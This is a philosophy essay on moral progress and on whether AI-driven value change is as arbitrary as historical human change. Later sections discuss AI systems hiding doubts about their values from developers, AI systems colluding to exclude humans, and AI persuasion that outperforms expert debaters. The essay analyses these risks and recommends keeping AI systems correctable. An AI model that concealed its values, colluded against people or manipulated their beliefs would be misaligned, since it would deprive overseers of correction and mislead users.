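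A Briton in 1750 might accept slavery on the old ground that slaves are prisoners of a just war (belief A), while also thinking that kidnapping is a crime and that nobody should be cruel for profit. His great-grandchildren think slavery is wrong because everyone has an equal claim to freedom (belief B). By their standards, the move from A to B is clearly an improvement. They share his views on kidnapping and cruelty, and those views also support B once people know how traders get their captives. Even his own rule about prisoners no longer supports A, because a kidnapped child is not a prisoner of war.

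Suppose instead that he accepts slavery because he thinks Africans are born to serve and that their wishes count for very little. The move is still an improvement by his great-grandchildren's standards, but by his own it is a loss, because it takes away property he thinks the owners were entitled to. The shared standards don't settle the matter, because both sides condemn cruelty to people whose wishes count but disagree about who those people are. If his view depends on a factual claim, such as that Africans cannot look after themselves, evidence may still change his mind. If his view doesn't depend on such a claim, the verdicts stay in conflict.

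Sweden banned smacking children in 1979 and dozens of countries have followed, but many parents elsewhere still consider it part of a good upbringing. Let A be the belief that parents should smack a disobedient child for the child's own good, and B the belief that nobody may hit a child. People on both sides want children to turn out well. If smacking makes children more aggressive and no better behaved, the move from A to B is an improvement by A's standards, by B's, and by the shared standard of how children turn out. If smacking makes them slightly better behaved and does no lasting harm, the move is still an improvement by B's standards, but it is a loss by A's and slightly worse by the shared standard.

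Evidence about the effects of smacking could therefore lead people to the same verdict, although it is hard to get. Children whose parents smack them tend to behave worse, but this may be partly because bad behaviour provokes smacking. And a parent who believes that God commands parents to smack their children will reject the change whatever researchers find.

Kitcher's test is also less decisive for smacking children than it was for slavery. A planter ignored what his slaves wanted, but a father who smacks his son for the boy's own good may not lack altruism and may just be wrong about what helps.

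The example so far has treated A as the belief of a whole society. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) objects to this way of talking. When people say that "they" accepted slavery in the American South, he asks who "they" were, since the slaves did not accept it and neither did many other Southerners. He argues that an apparent disagreement between two periods is often a disagreement within the earlier one, in which a small elite got its way.

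This is an important correction, but people can object to their own enslavement without thinking slavery is wrong. Many freed slaves in ancient Rome later owned slaves. Similarly, most children object to being smacked, and many later smack their own children.

### Does every generation congratulate itself?

When a society moves from moral belief A to moral belief B, people who hold B will nearly always approve of the change, because they use B to judge it. If the society had moved from B to A instead, people who held A would have approved of that. Critics of the idea of moral progress therefore suspect that each generation sees past changes as progress only because they led to its own beliefs.

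The critics are right that judging the change by B's standards tells us very little by itself. People who hold B would approve of the result whether their ancestors adopted B because of good arguments, bribes or a pill in the well. A favourable judgement by A's standards is much better evidence, because those standards were not guaranteed to favour B. Shared standards also help, since any that favour B over A count against going back. The descendants of the Briton who relied on the rule about prisoners can therefore say more than that they like their own values.

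Sauer gives two other replies. One is that the same suspicion would apply to science, because we also use present-day standards to judge modern physics better than belief in witchcraft. Nobody thinks this makes physics arbitrary, because it grew out of earlier beliefs as people found problems with them. *Moral Teleology* illustrates the point with a society of chess players. If they all woke up one morning as poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to look down on chess. But the switch would be the result of experience if chess suited only some of them, the others demanded rules more like those of poker, and each new rule worked well for more people than the last.

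The chess story is persuasive because the new rules suited more people, not because the players changed them gradually. A society can also get worse through small changes made by its own members. If each generation of parents hits its children a little harder than the last and thinks this is an improvement, the tenth generation may do things that would have horrified the first.

His other reply adapts John Stuart Mill's test for ranking two pleasures, which was to ask people who had tried both. Sauer says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. The test can also count against a reform. Americans banned alcohol in 1920 and, after living with the ban, repealed it in 1933. But Napoleon's restoration of slavery in the French colonies is an awkward case for Sauer. Former slaves in Guadeloupe fought his troops to prevent it, while many planters welcomed it, and both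 groups had lived with and without slavery. The test supports abolition if we ask only the former slaves, or if we count everyone equally, but a planter would accept neither condition.

### Progress without moral facts

Realists sometimes argue that moral progress must be progress towards moral truth, so there must be moral facts. Sauer accepts that moral progress happens but thinks he can explain it without such facts. He argues that social change is biased towards improvement, by which he mainly means more well-being, freedom and equality. People copy customs that seem to work well elsewhere, and they move to places that treat them better. Customs that serve people's interests therefore tend to spread.

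Sauer takes an example from Joseph Henrich. The medieval German city of Magdeburg developed laws under which a father was no longer held responsible for a murder his son committed. Over several centuries, more than 80 cities copied Magdeburg's charter, laws and institutions. Punishing only the murderer is a better deterrent, because he can't pass the penalty on to his family, and Sauer thinks it is also obviously fairer. A city could adopt the law to deter murder and become more just as a result.

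But people also copy unfair practices. Sugar planters copied profitable methods from one another, and slavery spread across the Caribbean with those methods. Migration was a weak check on slavery too. Slaves had the strongest reasons to leave, but their owners hunted them down when they tried. Sauer's mechanism favours the interests of people who are free to copy or to move, and the people a society treats worst are often not free to do either.

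Sauer's theory is also hard to test. He accepts that almost nothing improved for most of human history, and he expects future progress to come in bursts that may end in stagnation or decline. He could therefore explain many setbacks as the end of a burst, just as Huemer could blame any setback on bias.

Sauer also denies the convergence that Huemer wanted to explain. He thinks people in all cultures and periods have agreed about basic values, so there was no original disagreement. If he is right, people can use shared standards to settle more moral disputes than we might expect, though not the dispute over whose suffering counts.

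### Can procedure alone define progress?

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Marxist-influenced Frankfurt School, tries to define progress without relying on contested values. She is wary of ranking societies by what they believe, because Europeans often justified colonial rule by claiming to be more advanced than the people they ruled. In *Progress and Regression* (2025), she instead defines progress by how a change happens, as "a self-enriching experiential learning process" for solving problems (quoted in Sauer). Regression blocks this kind of learning, and Jaeggi thinks we can understand progress only as the absence of regression. On this definition, we could call the acceptance of gay people progress because of what a society learned in the process, without first taking a position on gay rights.

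Sauer argues that such learning is not enough for progress, because the Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews were also using experience to solve what they saw as a problem. He also argues that progress does not require it, because some changes, such as banning thalidomide or allowing gay couples to marry, improve people's lives without making anyone better at solving problems.

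Thalidomide is a poor example because the response to it looks very much like the kind of learning Jaeggi has in mind. Doctors prescribed the drug to pregnant women before anyone knew it caused severe birth defects, and the disaster led several governments to demand much stricter tests of new medicines.

The Wannsee example is much stronger. Jaeggi could reply that the officials were not really learning, because they had shut out the experience of the people they planned to kill. But then she has to explain why they should have listened to those people, and the obvious reason is that Jewish lives mattered as much as theirs. That is a moral claim about the content of a belief, which her definition was supposed to avoid.

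Sauer also doubts that the definition would prevent the abuse she fears. A colonial governor could as easily say that the people he ruled had failed to learn as that they had the wrong values. In Sauer's view, the mistake is to infer a right to interfere from such a judgement. Nobody thinks adults are entitled to invade a primary school because they read better than seven-year-olds.

He adds that a change for the better would still be one if somebody had forced it on people who learned nothing. The American Civil War comes close to such a case. The Union army freed slaves in the South while most of their owners still believed in slavery, and the freed people's lives improved before their former owners had learned anything. But within a few decades, white Southerners who had never learned to see black people as equals had taken the vote away from most of them and passed laws to segregate them.

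## Are human and AI-driven value change equally arbitrary?

AI systems already change what people believe by talking to them. If governments and companies also let AI systems make more of their decisions, what happens in society may depend less on people's values and more on the systems' values. In this section, a system has values if it reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others, whether or not it feels anything.

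Someone who is glad that people turned against slavery may still dread a change of values that machines bring about. According to the parity argument, she has no good reason to treat the two differently:

1. Human moral values came from processes indifferent to moral truth, such as natural selection.
2. Past changes in those values, including the rejection of slavery, came from such processes too.
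3. The values that AI systems hold or spread will also come from such processes, such as training and commercial competition.
4. If two changes in values both come from processes indifferent to moral truth, we have no principled reason to accept one and resist the other.
5. So we have no principled reason to accept past human changes and resist changes that AI systems bring about.

The first two premises are familiar debunking claims, and realists such as Huemer reject at least the second. It is hard to find anyone who defends all five steps. The economist Robin Hanson, who attributed the spread of liberal values to growing wealth, comes closest.

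### Hanson on descendants and drift

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future AI systems will be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and he expects those systems to pass these on to the AI systems they help build. He concludes that fighting such descendants because they seem strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

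This is a weak reason for anyone who accepts the first premise of the parity argument. If natural selection is indifferent to moral truth, what it favours is no guide to what we should want. For example, people who use contraception know they will leave fewer descendants, but that alone doesn't make them mistaken.

Hanson (2025) has a better argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us all. By his summary, they argue that it is hard to tell from how a mind was trained what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from human evolution that people would like sucralose. They conclude that a powerful AI would want strange things, and would kill us to get most of them. Hanson objects that this argument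 proves far too much, because it applies equally to any descendants whom culture or natural selection has changed.

One reader replied to Hanson that most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine. Random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin it, but engineers can improve it because they change it on purpose and know what they are doing. This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but it doesn't show that human-driven value change is less arbitrary than AI-driven change, because Hanson thinks that human values have mostly changed without anyone guiding them.

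Hanson (2012) wrote in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* that values change faster when human capacities grow faster, so older people now live to see younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he describes finding out in old age that even a society's deepest values seem to have changed.

Philosophers and economists call it value drift when values change without anyone choosing the change or any standard guiding it. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, worries that cultural norms are drifting in this way. So even if human and AI-driven value change are equally arbitrary, we might need to worry more about human value change rather than less about AI.

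### Are other people's values as alien as a machine's?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks human values are fragile, meaning that a future could be worthless if it lacked just one of them. For instance, beings who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever. The usual example of alien values is a "paperclipper", an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

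In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether this worry also applies to other people. The best argument he has found for fragility is that two standards can agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. For example, sweetness is a fair guide to which fruit is ripe, but the sweetest substance a chemist can make isn't fruit. The argument isn't limited to machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most practical questions. But if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might empty it of life to end all suffering.

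Carlsmith points out that if even small differences in values are disastrous, then everyone else is a paperclipper relative to you, and so is the person you will be after reading a book that changes your mind. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks many people would create something far better than paperclips if they controlled the future. He suggests that the problem comes largely from imagining that one agent controls everything. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because laws and rivals kept any one of them from taking over.

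Yudkowsky's own answer to the parity argument comes from his 2008 blog posts on metaethics. He accepts that evolution gave us our values but denies that this makes them optional. He imagined aliens who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turns out to mean a prime number of pebbles. On his account, the aliens are asking which heaps are prime, while we are asking about such things as happiness, freedom and fairness, so they don't disagree with us about what is right. Evolution explains why we ask our question, but it is not part of the answer, so learning about evolution doesn't make cruelty any better. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* quotes his remark that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser "are just different optimization processes" and do not disagree about anything.

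Yudkowsky therefore accepts the first premise and rejects the fourth. His answer works well for the pebble-sorters but less well for a planter. If the planter and the abolitionist mean the same thing by "right", one of them is mistaken, but if they mean different things, they have nothing to argue about, like the two maximisers. Yudkowsky recommends against treating other human beings as if they meant something different by "right". This advice assumes that people's values would be similar enough if they thought them through, and Carlsmith points out that nobody has yet given a good defence of this assumption.

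### Why a similar origin doesn't settle the matter

Suppose two towns each toss a coin to decide whether to allow torture, and one bans it while the other allows it. Neither toss depended on whether torture is wrong, so neither result is evidence about that. But people in both towns have plenty of reason to prefer the ban, because torture hurts people and they don't want to be hurt. The fourth premise is false if it means that changes with similar origins must be equally acceptable. A similar origin shows only that we can't defend one change over the other by saying it came from a better source.

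A debunker can answer that our preference for the ban also has an off-track origin. But if that leaves us with no reason to prefer either result, it leaves us with no reason to accept the changes that AI systems bring about. The debunker's answer also undermines the complaint that treating the two kinds of change differently is unprincipled. That complaint relies on the value of treating like cases alike, which comes from the same evolution and culture as our other values. The parity argument works only if that value survives debunking, and if one value can survive, others may too.

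Hanson supports his side with the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have been horrified by modern values. We are glad, he suggests, that they didn't make us more like them. In the essay before *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not controlled us. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

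Hanson can't easily use this second test, because he denies that reasoning caused much of the change. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, that looks like a reason to influence them more. Carlsmith accepts this but is still uncomfortable with controlling what future people value.

### Would AI systems discover moral truths?

For a realist, much depends on whether AI systems could find moral truths for themselves. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls it "natural alignment" when an AI system shares our values because it has discovered the same ones. She thinks this is possible but would fail if people controlled such systems by force, because the systems would not willingly preserve norms used to suppress them. That may be true of norms about obedience, but it is less clear why it would be true of moral knowledge in general, since a prisoner can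 still know that murder is wrong.

In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, lukstafi reports that Carlsmith, who is sceptical of moral realism, doubts that intelligent agents would all converge on moral truth. Yudkowsky gives a reason for similar doubts in a passage Carlsmith quotes. A system with false beliefs about the world will make bad predictions and can learn from them, but reality does not "hit back" in the same way against a system with bad goals.

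However, reality didn't correct the planters' goals in that way either, and realists think people found some moral truths anyway. If people found them through a general ability to reason, as Singer suggests, a machine that reasons better might find them too. Resisting its conclusions could then be like resisting the abolitionists. A realist who fears AI-driven change has to say that such systems would lack this ability or wouldn't act on what they found.

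Today's language models are a poor test of this because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that condemns slavery was trained on millions of condemnations of slavery, so its agreement adds little independent evidence. A better test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1700, then give it the life stories of former slaves and see whether its judgement of slavery changed. Even if it did, this would show only that a machine can reach the abolitionists' conclusion from what people in 1700 already valued.

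The way developers train these models is also a problem for third-factor explanations. Enoch's explanation relied on survival being good and on natural selection favouring it. Training instead favours whatever earns a high score, and nobody thinks high scores are good in themselves. If the scores come from people who rate a model's answers, its verdicts are no more closely connected to moral truth than the raters' beliefs are.

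Killoren's version fits AI systems better. Suppose that a slave's pain made it wrong to whip him and led him to write about being whipped, and that a model condemns whipping because it learned from his account. The pain then helps explain both why the whipping was wrong and why the model condemns it. But developers could train the same model to defend whipping without removing the slave's account from the training data.

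An AI system might also turn debunking arguments against its own values. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that a system that takes such arguments seriously will care where its values came from and will find that they came from people. It will also know that people are products of natural selection and often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth. They compare the system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who hides her doubts until she leaves home. A system could hide its doubts in the same way even if the debunking arguments were unsound, so the danger doesn't depend on which view of morality is correct.

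Dale and Saad therefore recommend building systems that people can correct and that change their values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a right one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member might not persuade the rest, so a bad argument would usually lead to no action.

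### Whose values set the standard?

On Street's constructivism, what you have reason to do follows from what you already value. A paperclipper, like Gibbard's coherent Caligula, would then make no mistake by its own standards, but our values would give us excellent reasons to stop it. If a defender of the parity argument calls this arbitrary, a constructivist can reply that there is no further standard that our reasons fail to meet.

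The answer is different when an AI system changes people's own minds. The English merchant discussed earlier condemns kidnapping but invests in the slave trade because he thinks the captives are prisoners of war. If a chatbot showed him evidence that traders had kidnapped them, he would be better off by his own standards. But he would be worse off by his original standards if it flattered him for months until he no longer minded kidnapping, even if he felt content. AI would have caused both changes, so a constructivist can't accept or reject AI-driven change as a whole.

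Other constructivists have to decide whose values count. Dale and Saad describe a simple version on which moral facts are whatever the attitudes of actual moral thinkers would settle into after fully informed reflection. If AI systems count as moral thinkers, a company might change the moral facts by running a billion copies of one system. Constructivists who exclude AI systems have to explain why. Dale and Saad suggest that debunking might discredit some reasons for excluding them. If people are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with any, the bias is not evidence of what those minds deserve.

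Expressivists such as Blackburn would judge both human and AI-driven value change by their current values, and would condemn a future without happiness whether humans or AI brought it about. Error theorists think that neither kind of change is morally better or worse than the other. Their view comes as close as any to the parity argument's conclusion, but they can still resist a change because they and the people they love would hate to live with it.

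### What AI persuasion does

The third premise covers the values AI systems spread as well as those they hold, and there is now good evidence that they can spread views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

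The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the stances, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a stance supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

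The advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

If people changed their minds because they received more relevant information, the process was not obviously off-track. Many Britons turned against the slave trade after Clarkson gave them a lot of information about it. But the experimenters told the AI systems which side to argue for, so the direction of the change did not depend on which side was right.

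The first three experiments measured opinions about policy, and deep moral beliefs may be harder to change. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots changed people's moral views.

### Differences between the two kinds of change

If a similar origin doesn't make two changes equally acceptable, other differences may matter. One is that people start from shared values. In a conversation Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone suggests to Hanson that an AI system could have any values, while human biology limits what people can value. Hanson replies that anthropology shows how much human values vary. He also expects AI systems to be fairly human-like, because they will fill jobs that people designed for people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems will share our values if they fit into our economy. For example, a clerk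 can do his job well without sharing any of his employer's values.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a different objection to treating unfamiliar values as a threat. If we were harmed whenever people who don't share our values joined the world, ordinary population growth would harm us too, yet most of us are better off for having other people to trade with. In the discussion that includes *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, another reader replied that people's concerns overlap far more than this suggests. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air, and most people care somewhat about one another. The world would be much worse if it filled up with people who would cheat or kill whenever they could get away with it.

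Shared human concerns matter, but they don't guarantee a good result. Slaveholders and slaves shared a biology, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years. Their shared concerns did give slaves something to appeal to. A reader in London knew what it would be like to lose a child, so a slave's account of losing one could move her. An AI system without comparable concerns could understand the same account perfectly and not care about it.

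Whether the people affected can object probably matters more than where values start. Slaves ran away, revolted and published their life stories, and owners could not ignore them completely because they needed slave labour. If AI systems did all the work and controlled the weapons, people who disliked the result might have no comparable leverage. Hanson expects laws and social incentives to restrain AI systems as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that they would if the systems had most of the power. Having many AI systems with different values would not be enough to protect people either, because, as Carlsmith points out, the systems might make peace with one another and leave out humans, who would have nothing to offer them.

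Speed matters for a similar reason. Hanson says that human culture changes fast too, and he doesn't see why we should care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience. But people experience things at human speed, and they need time to find out what a change does to them and to organise against it. The end of forced labour for former slaves in the Caribbean came 51 years after the founding of the London society. If a society's values changed within a month, nobody would have lived with the new ones long enough to report that they were worse. Slow change isn't good in itself, though, because people remained enslaved while abolition was under way.

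Of the differences between human and AI-driven value change, the persuasion experiments bear most directly on the concentration of influence. Clarkson could speak to only one meeting at a time, and his opponents could hold their own. A single AI model can hold millions of conversations at once, and whoever trains it can change what it argues in all of them. The effect could be much like that of the planters paying only the preachers they agreed with. A company might keep adjusting its model until customers and regulators stopped complaining, without intending to change anyone's morals, and a generation might grow up with the views the model still expressed. If most people consulted the same model, their agreement would also be weaker evidence, because it would not be independent.

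None of these differences separates all human changes from all AI-driven ones. Conquerors who imposed their religion on a defeated people concentrated influence and punished anyone who objected. An AI system that translated a labourer's complaint for readers in another country would help someone affected by a practice to be heard. By these tests, the change the conquerors imposed deserves more suspicion than a change prompted by the translation.
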